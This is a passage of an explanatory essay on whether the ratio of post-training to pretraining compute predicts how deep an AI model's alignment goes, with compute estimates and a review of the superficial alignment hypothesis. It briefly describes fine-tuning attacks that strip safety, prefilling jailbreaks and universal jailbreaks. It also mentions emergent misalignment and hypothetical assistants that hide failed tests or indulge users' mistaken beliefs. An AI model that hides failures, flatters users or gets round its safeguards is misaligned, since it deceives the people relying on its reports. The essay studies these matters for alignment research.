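# Does the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute predict how deep alignment goes?

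## The claim, and what "deep" alignment could mean

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict general text. Later training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions, acknowledges the limits of its knowledge and declines to help with serious harm. Alignment means both the effort to make a model behave in these intended ways and the degree to which it does.

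Developers have traditionally done most of their alignment work in post-training but used most of their computing power for pretraining. Many people infer from this imbalance that alignment is shallow and easy to remove. The inference rests on the compute ratio, which is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute, both counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Testing the inference takes some preparation because the stages differ in more than the amount of compute they use, and "shallow" can mean several things.

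### The stages of training

The sequence is easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. During pretraining, the model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding text).

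*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and then works through the solution. Predicting that solution requires understanding multi-digit multiplication. Predicting stories and forum threads likewise pushes the model to represent what different characters want and how they talk. Pretraining on such text produces a base model, which can continue all sorts of documents, whether helpful or vicious.

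Midtraining uses the same objective as pretraining but different text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens that favoured mathematics, code and question answering, with some instructions and written-out reasoning included to prepare the model for post-training. At this stage, a model might learn that a geometry problem is usually followed by a step-by-step solution. Olmo 3 was then trained briefly on long documents so that it could handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens.

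Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. One example might pair a request to shorten an email with a good short version. The model learns from many such pairs to carry out a request instead of continuing the text. Mathematically, SFT differs little from the training that precedes it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retraces the later training of a small model from the earlier OLMo 2 family. It uses essentially the same next-token objective for midtraining and SFT, except that in SFT only the tokens in the assistant's replies count toward the loss.

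Preference training uses comparisons between answers. For example, if a rater prefers a medical answer that admits uncertainty to one that bluffs, training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate preference model on such choices. They then use reinforcement learning (RL) to update the language model towards those of its own responses that the preference model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and adjusts the language model directly, making each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Most providers depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), though they disclose little about how they do it.

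RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a rater to score the model's output. The program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether code passes its tests. In the OLMo 2 study, the reward is ten times the checker's score, with a small penalty if the model drifts too far from a reference copy. Developers use RLVR mainly to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

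Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can use a great deal of compute without teaching a model anything about honesty or harm. The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute can therefore rise while alignment compute, the part of post-training compute that trains values, honesty or safety, stays tiny.

### The claim and the reasons for it

The claim starts from the difference in compute between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the alignment phase has traditionally taken a minor fraction of total training computation. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) argues that because pretraining takes most of the compute and data, tendencies a model acquires early "may be difficult to overwrite". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and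 colleagues, 2026) warns that adding alignment only after pretraining can make values "a thin overlay, rather than deeply rooted". *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern that such alignment stays shallow and fragile, changing behaviour without much altering the capabilities underneath.

These statements are hedged, with "may" and "can" throughout. They also rest on different reasons, and only some of the reasons concern the ratio.

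*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the argument from size a mathematical form. Its theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset (pretraining) and a small one (alignment), then trained a little further on a third. The model's fit to each of the first two datasets worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger, the fit to the alignment data decays roughly a thousand times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. However, the theorem is about the amount of data, not compute. Data and compute increase roughly together in SFT, but in RL a model can generate many long responses to a single prompt, so training on a modest set of problems can use an enormous amount of compute.

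Minder and colleagues put more weight on the order and variety of training. They argue that training appears to be path-dependent, so what a model is trained on early can have lasting effects. Pretraining also covers a far wider range of contexts than post-training, which gives more opportunities to train good behaviour. If order matters most, the effects of a small amount of early alignment training could outlast those of a large amount added late, whatever the compute ratio.

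There is also reason to doubt that a small amount of post-training must have small effects. Marks and colleagues hold that a base model can already simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, a little training can have a large effect because it draws on what pretraining has already built. They point to experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. The superficial alignment hypothesis also starts from the premise that most of the substance comes from pretraining. That premise supports the idea that post-training adds little, but it does not necessarily follow that what it adds is weak.

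### Four meanings of depth

When people call alignment deep, they may mean that it survives further training. If a company fine-tunes an aligned model on its own documents, how much of the safe behaviour remains? Experiments that test this, called removal studies here, supply much of the evidence that alignment is shallow. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning even on harmless instructions can weaken a model's safety, and that harmful examples weaken it more. Measuring this persistence requires doing the further training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models that had seen a sample of specialist text about music before a training stage devoted to it with models that had not. The two groups performed alike after that stage, but differed substantially after one more round of fine-tuning, on general instructions. Although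 this experiment used music, the same measurement problem applies to safety, because good behaviour at release does not show how long it will last.

Resistance to adversarial prompts is a separate property, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. It is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. Li and colleagues rank plain harmful requests as the weakest attack, followed by prompts that an algorithm has optimised to elicit compliance, then prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the reply ("Sure, here is") and the model continues from there. They rank fine-tuning attacks as the hardest to defend against.

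Depth is not a single scale, because extension to new situations need not involve an attacker and so falls outside that ranking. Minder and colleagues test it with moral dilemmas that their training never targeted. In one, an AI discovers that results in the trial of a life-saving drug are fabricated, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can still get the drug. Results depend heavily on how far the test is from the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that midtraining on stories about well-behaved AIs helped on multiple-choice questions close to those stories, but lost most of its advantage over midtraining on stories about badly behaved AIs in realistic conversations and tasks.

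Depth can also mean how much of the network carries the behaviour. Researchers can look for a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and delete it. If deleting one pattern stops the model from refusing, then refusal depends on a small, separable part of the model, even if it looked reliable from outside.

A model's alignment can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in another. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse help with forgery, using thousands of requests disguised with role-play, flattery or fake emergencies. Attackers spend weeks trying clever prompts, and all of them fail. An insurance company then fine-tunes the model on two thousand ordinary claims letters, and afterwards the model tells anyone who asks how to copy a signature. Its alignment was deep against prompts but shallow against fine-tuning. It also hadn't learned much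 about honesty in general, because even before the fine-tuning it would round up a sales figure when a user hinted that a bigger number would be welcome.

Real models are similarly uneven. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections on values into training documents, for some models throughout pretraining and for others only in midtraining. Adding them only in midtraining was enough to make a model resist adversarial prompts, but it did not improve the model's choices in the unfamiliar dilemmas. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared scores on a large set of alignment tests across the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but a model's score on one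 test is a poor predictor of its score on another. A claim that the compute ratio predicts "depth" therefore needs to specify which kind of depth.

### Three rival predictors

Besides the compute ratio, two things could predict how deep alignment goes. One is the absolute amount of alignment training, measured by compute or by number of examples. The other is the content and timing of that training, including what the examples teach, how varied they are, and whether they come early or late in training. Three invented models, with compute in arbitrary units, illustrate the difference.

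| Model | Pretraining compute | Post-training compute | Of which alignment compute | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 2% |
| B | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 50% |
| C | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 2% |

If the compute ratio is the right predictor, B should have the deepest alignment, and A and C should be equal. If the absolute amount matters instead, C should have the deepest, and A and B should be equal. It may seem odd to credit B with deep alignment because of its mathematics training. Counting only alignment compute in the numerator avoids this, and the ratio is then 1% for all three models, so their alignment should be equally deep. If content and timing determine depth, the table doesn't include the information needed to make a prediction.

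Experiments can distinguish between the candidate explanations by changing one factor at a time. The ratio would gain support if more pretraining, without any change to the alignment training, made the alignment easier to remove. The absolute amount of alignment training would gain support if more examples of the same kind, at the same point in training, made alignment deeper, and if the amount of pretraining made no difference. Content and timing would gain support if models with equal compute budgets differed in depth because of what they learned or when they learned it.

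Minder and colleagues tested timing by training models on exactly the same set of tokens in a different order, so that some saw the reflections early and others saw them late. Jagadeesh and colleagues' design tests content, though less cleanly. They gave two models the same amount of RL, but for one they replaced 5% of the usual data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. Since total compute was equal, the ratio cannot explain any difference between the two models. But the replacement also increased the amount of alignment training, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of amount from that of content. A better check is to compare two versions of the 5%, one drawn only from health conversations and one that leaves health out.

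Different factors may predict different kinds of depth. For example, the amount of training might determine how well a model resists prompts, while the timing of that training determines how it behaves in new situations.

### Prediction and cause

The compute ratio predicts alignment depth if the two are correlated across existing models, even if changing the ratio alone would not change depth. Such a correlation could easily arise without causation, because models with higher ratios tend to be newer, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

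The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading AI systems by trying to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Experts needed about forty times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, a technique that works across a whole range of such requests, in the later system as in the earlier one. Marks and colleagues note that post-training grew substantially during 2025. These two facts don't show how much of the improvement lies in the model itself, or whether the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute produced it. Over six months, a developer can also improve its safety examples or train a model to think about a request before answering it. It can add protection outside the model too. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) lists content moderation and external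 policy enforcement among the measures that developers can apply at deployment, and these can block a harmful answer without changing the model's weights.

A regulator who could see only compute figures might still use a mere correlation for a rough first sorting of models, as long as developers kept training them the way they do now. The correlation would be much less useful to a developer who wanted deeper alignment. A developer can easily raise the ratio by doing more RL on mathematics problems, but if the ratio is only a sign of other improvements, the extra training could leave the model's alignment as shallow as before.

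## How large the ratio is in real models

### Counting the compute

A network with N weights performs about 2N arithmetic operations (FLOP) to process one token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds about 4N per token, since the algorithm also works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. Pretraining on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. *How far can reasoning models scale*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same rule. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, so N counts only the active weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active.

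SFT also takes about 6N FLOPs per token. RL takes more, about 8N, because the model has to generate the responses it trains on. Generation takes about 2N per token and training takes another 6N.

Take a model with 32 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, which is close to the largest Olmo 3.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Ratio to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
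| Pretraining | 6 trillion | 6N | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| SFT | 1 billion | 6N | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.0002 |
| RL, 50 million responses of 10,000 tokens | 500 billion | 8N | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.11 |

If 5% of the RL responses train alignment, as in OpenAI's experiment on beneficial traits, and those responses are as long as the rest, the ratio of alignment compute to pretraining compute is about 0.006.

N cancels in all these ratios, so only the token counts matter. With T tokens of post-training, the ratio is T/D for SFT and 8T/6D for RL. The same RL run would have a ratio of 0.02 if the model had been pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, as the larger DeepSeek-V4 model was. A developer can thus cut the ratio to less than a fifth of its value by pretraining on more tokens, without changing post-training.

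The compute used in actual RL runs differs somewhat from 8N per token. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model first generates 16 responses to each problem. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them succeed, the system drops the problem. Otherwise the model continues to a full set of 128, and a second filter removes more problems. A discarded response uses 2N per token for generation and no compute for training. If the model in the example discarded half of what it generated, its RL ratio would drop from 0.11 to 0.07. Running separate models to grade the responses adds compute back. These corrections are small compared with the differences between real models.

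### From chat models to reasoning models

Few developers publish their compute in FLOP. Some give GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran), which must be converted to FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and SFT but only 5–20% in RL, because RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses the hardware less efficiently. A ratio of GPU-hours therefore tends to overstate the ratio of FLOP, by a factor of two at the midpoints of these ranges.

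Before reasoning models, post-training used little compute compared with pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining a chat model and 5,000 for post-training, a ratio of 0.2%. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, says pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, shows how uncertain the later figures can be. Epoch AI estimated early on that R1's RL generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of V3's pretraining compute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the GPU hours that DeepSeek has since disclosed, 147,000 for RL and 2.8 million for V3, to get 5%. As a ratio of FLOP, 5% is probably still too high. At the chips' peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second,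 and with Epoch AI's range for utilisation in RL, 147,000 hours come to between 0.3 and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 1–4% of V3's pretraining compute.

According to the textbook, RL for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, which is about 134,000 GPU-hours. If those GPUs were about as fast as DeepSeek's, then by the same conversion the RL used 2–9% as much compute as pretraining.

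OpenAI has not published this ratio for o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Nvidia spent 140,000 GPU-hours on the RL stage of its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to less than 1% of the original base model's pretraining. To estimate the RL for Microsoft's reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI multiplies 90 training steps by 64 problems per step, 8 responses per problem and a guessed 10,000 tokens per response. This gives about 460 million tokens, or less than 0.01% of pretraining.

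At the other end, a chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 put RL compute roughly equal to pretraining compute. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reports a post-training budget above 10% of the cost of pretraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor, states in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training this coding model used more compute than pretraining its base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports a launch graphic in which about 85% of total compute went into Cursor's own additional training and RL. This gives a ratio of about 5.7 (85/15), which is an upper limit because the additional training may include more next-token prediction on code, which counts as midtraining here.

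| Model | Date | Ratio | What the numerator covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical models when the EU drafted its AI Act | Early 2020s | 1–11% | All post-training | Estimated |
| o1 | 2024 | Under 10% | Reasoning training | Estimated |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | All post-training | Disclosed, in GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1–4% | RL | Estimated from disclosed GPU-hours |
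| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | Under 1% | RL | Estimated from disclosed GPU-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | Under 0.01% | RL | Estimated |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | RL | Disclosed, in a chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | All post-training | Disclosed, as a share of cost |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | 2–9% | RL | Estimated from disclosed GPU-hours |
| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | Over 100% | All post-training | Disclosed |
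| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Up to about 570% | RL and other additional training | Disclosed, reported second-hand |

The highest ratios in the table have risen quickly. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much training compute as it had given o1 four months earlier, which Epoch AI interprets as referring only to reasoning training. Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5. Across the industry, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, a ratio of 1% would pass 100% in about ten months. This growth can't last, because once RL takes up much of a developer's total compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also cautions that there is little public data on how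 RL scales.

However, the ratio does not rise steadily from one model to the next. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Olmo 3.1 came out five months after Grok 4 but have far lower ratios. The difference is partly due to the developers' goals. Cursor wanted a model that excelled at coding and started from a base model that another company, Moonshot AI, had already pretrained, so nearly all of Cursor's own compute went into later stages. A developer that pretrains its own general model has to divide its compute between pretraining and later stages.

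The ratio can also rise because pretraining shrinks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training instead of building a larger base model. If alignment depth followed the ratio, making the base model smaller would deepen alignment even if the alignment training stayed the same.

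### How much feedback the compute buys

A model with a high ratio may have been taught less than the ratio suggests. In the simplest form of RLVR, each response receives only a pass or fail grade, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the average grade carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is one bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.1, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.01.

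Microsoft AI filters problems for the same reason. Its training method compares each response with the others to the same problem, and makes the response more likely if it scored above their average and less likely if it scored below. If every response passes or every response fails, the scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

The RL run in the example produced 50 million responses, so its marks carry at most 50 million bits, or about 6 megabytes. SFT gives the model a target at every token. If the model learned just one bit from each of the billion SFT tokens, SFT would supply 125 megabytes, twenty times the RL maximum, using less than 1/600 of the compute.

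Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes this argument and tests one of its consequences. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model with RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 responses to each. At one bit per response, the run supplied about 320,000 bits. If that is all the model has to absorb, a very small change to its weights should be enough to hold it. The researchers therefore froze the original weights and trained only an add-on of about 3 million numbers, and the model learned as well as it did when all its weights were trained. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained with RL alone, gives about 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, from the 5.3 million responses it produced during training.

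The compute ratio can rise without any increase in feedback, because the mark stays the same size however long the response is. If the model in the example wrote 20,000 tokens per response instead of 10,000, its RL ratio would double to 0.22, but the marks would still carry at most 6 megabytes. Reasoning models write longer responses as training goes on. Microsoft AI raised its limit on response length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 during training.

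The one-bit limit applies only to pass-or-fail marks. To train honesty, Microsoft AI sorts answers into five categories, from confident and correct to confident and wrong, with declining to answer in between. A five-way mark can carry up to 2.3 bits. DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced the last RL stage with distillation, in which the model writes a response and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible token at each step. This gives the model far more information per response than a single mark does.

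A small amount of information also does not imply a small change in behaviour. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that the argument about bits makes RL look too inefficient to work, yet RL has been very successful. Part of the answer may be that RL can strengthen something the model already does some of the time. Imagine a coding assistant that admits a failed test in half of its reports and hides it in the other half. A few thousand marks against hiding could make it admit nearly every failure, because it can already write both kinds of report and only has to learn which kind to write. The argument about bits therefore doesn't support the view that alignment training must be shallow, but it does show that a thousandfold increase in RL compute need not mean a thousandfold increase in what the model learns.

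### Training that a model inherits

Distillation is also part of the reason Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning have low ratios. Before starting RL, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra with SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft did the same for Phi-4-reasoning with reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models gained some of the benefit of RL that other companies had run, but their ratios don't include that compute.

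Developers also distil from their own models. Microsoft AI used RL to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then used their responses as SFT data for a single model, which received only a light final round of RL. While training the specialists, it also sometimes switched to a newer base model and used SFT on responses from an earlier RL run to catch it up. About a million responses were enough to match the performance of the model that generated them.

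Suppose a developer copies the RL-trained model in the example in this way, using a million responses of 10,000 tokens each. SFT on those 10 billion tokens gives the copy a ratio of 0.0017, against 0.11 for the original. The two models might be equally good at mathematics, although their ratios differ by a factor of about 67. Adding the original's RL to the copy's ratio would be the right way to count the total compute needed to produce the copy, but it would overstate how much training the copy's behaviour has had, because the copy's own weights never went through that RL.

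The choice matters a good deal for the newest models. DeepSeek-V4's developers distilled more than ten specialists into one student. If each specialist's RL run had used as many tokens as the one in the example, each run would have taken about 2% as much compute as the larger model's pretraining, and all of them together more than 20%. Counting only the student's own last stage would leave out all of that compute. Epoch AI and its co-authors note that the usual sum also omits other compute, such as that used to train reward models and generate synthetic text. Generating synthetic data for Phi-4, the base model of Phi-4-reasoning, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

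### The share that trains alignment

Most of the growth in post-training has gone into skills. Cursor's very high ratios come from training models to write software, and they don't show how much work went into honesty or safety. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers trained reasoning, tool use and alignment with human preferences together in one RL stage, so their figure of over 10% is only an upper limit on alignment compute.

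Microsoft AI gives a rare breakdown for one stage, the SFT that combined its three specialists.

| Training data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and competitive coding | 56% | 89% |
| Coding and other tasks with tools | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

A third of the examples were about helpfulness and safety, but they took up only 2% of the tokens, and so about 2% of the stage's compute, because they were much shorter. The science and coding examples were about 26 times as long on average. A solution to a hard mathematics problem can take tens of thousands of tokens, while a good answer to someone asking how to pick a lock might take a few sentences. Some of the helpfulness and safety data covers things like when to use emojis, so the share that teaches values is even smaller. The 2% applies only to this stage, though. Microsoft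 AI also did a separate RL run for helpfulness and safety, and aimed the final round of RL mainly at safety, needless refusals and style.

In the earlier example, 5% of RL responses trained alignment, and the alignment ratio was 0.006. If those responses were also 26 times shorter than the others, and total compute stayed the same, they would take only 0.2% of the RL compute, and the alignment ratio would fall to about 0.0002. They would still receive 5% of all the marks, and more than 5% of the feedback if their marks were finer than pass or fail.

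Microsoft AI found that the balance of examples, rather than tokens, mattered when it mixed the data. Science and coding dominated the tokens, but in practice this did not harm helpfulness or safety. The finding covers the model's behaviour at the end of training and doesn't show how well that behaviour would survive further training. It is still a reason to count alignment examples as well as alignment compute, since the two measures can differ by a factor of sixteen within a single stage.

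## How little post-training has to add: the superficial alignment hypothesis

A thousand examples can be enough to turn a base model into a usable assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *LIMA* by applying SFT to Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA model, using exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs and no preference training or RL. The examples contain about 750,000 tokens, so even ten passes over them come to 7.5 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of a one-trillion-token pretraining run.

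The researchers chose the examples carefully, taking 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, writing 200 themselves, and drawing the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading systems of the time. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

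Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which kind of text to produce in conversation with people. A base model could follow a question with another exam question, a sarcastic forum reply or a patient explanation, and post-training makes it give the explanation. If that is most of what post-training does, a small set of examples should be enough.

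"Alignment" here means any training that produces an assistant, and safety was a small part of that training. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed a full or partial refusal of a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It gave unsafe responses more often when the intent was implicit.

### Comparing models token by token

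Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 questions. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

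The models differed mostly in words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot", and mostly matched on facts. In one answer, the word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's size were also the base model's first choices. The differences were greatest in the first few tokens and shrank as the answer went on.

This method makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model predicts each token given what the chat model has already written. Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but", a base model will probably continue with a refusal, even if it would never have begun that way itself. A few tokens can therefore determine the rest of the answer.

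*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how much those few tokens matter in models trained with RLVR. The base and RL models gave almost identical next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions under one RL method, and at more than 98% under a stricter one. The team let the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but substituted the RL model's token wherever the two models differed strongly. With the stricter method, replacing fewer than 4% of tokens roughly tripled accuracy, from 8% to 25%, which is about the RL model's own level.

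### Alignment by prompt

If a base model only needs steering towards the right style, a prompt might be enough, without further training. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three sample conversations. In one, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant explains why it won't help and suggests better ways to deal with the theft. AI judges scored answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety.

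| Base model | Average score, URIAL prompt | Average score, post-trained version | Safety, URIAL prompt | Safety, post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | 4.92 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

With a bare template instead of URIAL, the largest model scored only 1.50 on safety. A thousand-token prompt was therefore enough to make it decline most harmful requests. The safety scores don't show how it would respond if a user told it to ignore the sample conversations.

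The prompt beat post-training on the two stronger base models but not on the weakest. This makes it harder to treat a low compute ratio as a sign of shallow alignment, because better pretraining may leave less for post-training to add. A low ratio could simply mean that the base model needed little help.

### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) that the supporting experiments mostly tested chat style, by asking judges which answer they preferred. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples and tested them on tasks with standard benchmarks. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D as a power law, P = aD^(1/b).

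For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The fitted accuracy is about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with all 7,500. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. In coding, where b was 23.43, a tenfold increase multiplies the score by only about 1.1. These curves keep rising where the hypothesis would suggest they level off, although the gain from each extra example shrinks quickly.

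Style improved faster than skill. When the researchers sorted the models' mistakes by type, they found that 100 examples removed most of the formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more examples. They also trained the same base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%, yet an AI judge preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time. A model can therefore get higher preference scores while solving about a third as many problems, which is a reason for caution about the ratings in the LIMA and URIAL experiments.

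Post-training could also add facts. The researchers collected 100 news events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and fine-tuned two versions of the model on them. The base model then answered 65% of direct questions about the events correctly, and a version already trained in multi-step reasoning answered 81%. On questions that needed one more step, such as naming the father of the artist who had 2023's most-streamed song on Spotify, the scores were 37% and 55%. In a later summary, Raghavendra describes additional SFT as useful but expensive for its marginal gains.

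Nathan Lambert, whose textbook is quoted earlier on DeepSeek-R1's compute, argues in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours the base model already has. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then gains much of its speed from better aerodynamics. He still calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because post-training draws out far more than style. Long chains of reasoning, for example, change which problems a model can solve. His best evidence that post-training builds on existing abilities is that RL on a few thousand mathematics problems can beat SFT on millions of worked solutions, which would be hard to explain if RL had to teach mathematics from nothing. He concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

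Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, express the idea of elicitation as a formula. Developers often run RL with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible result of such training gives each response y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is the response's original probability, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model corrects a customer's mistaken belief about a refund in 1% of its answers and plays along in 99%. If correcting the customer earns one more point of reward and β is 0.1, the odds of a correction rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model now corrects the customer more than 99% of the time, although it has learned no new ability.

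The same formula shows the limits of elicitation. If the base model would practically never produce a response, multiplying its probability does little. Li and Liu call it capability creation when training brings such behaviour within reach, for instance through search, tools or demonstrations from a stronger model. They stress that both SFT and RL can elicit or create capabilities, so knowing which method was used doesn't tell us how much it added.

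### Measuring the addition in bits

Much of this dispute depends on loosely defined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure the length of a computer program instead. They define a task T by its possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

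C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program may also use a model's weights θ, without counting them towards its length, the shortest length becomes C(T_δ | θ).

Without a pretrained model, a program that solves 70% of GSM8K problems would have to contain everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and do arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With a pretrained model, the program only has to contain whatever makes the model use what it has learned. The difference between the two lengths, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. No particular length is the cutoff for "short", so the researchers plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

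No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. The researchers therefore build many programs and keep the best, which gives an upper limit on the true length. They build them in three ways, matching the three kinds of evidence that others had offered for the hypothesis:

- A data program contains training examples. It fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
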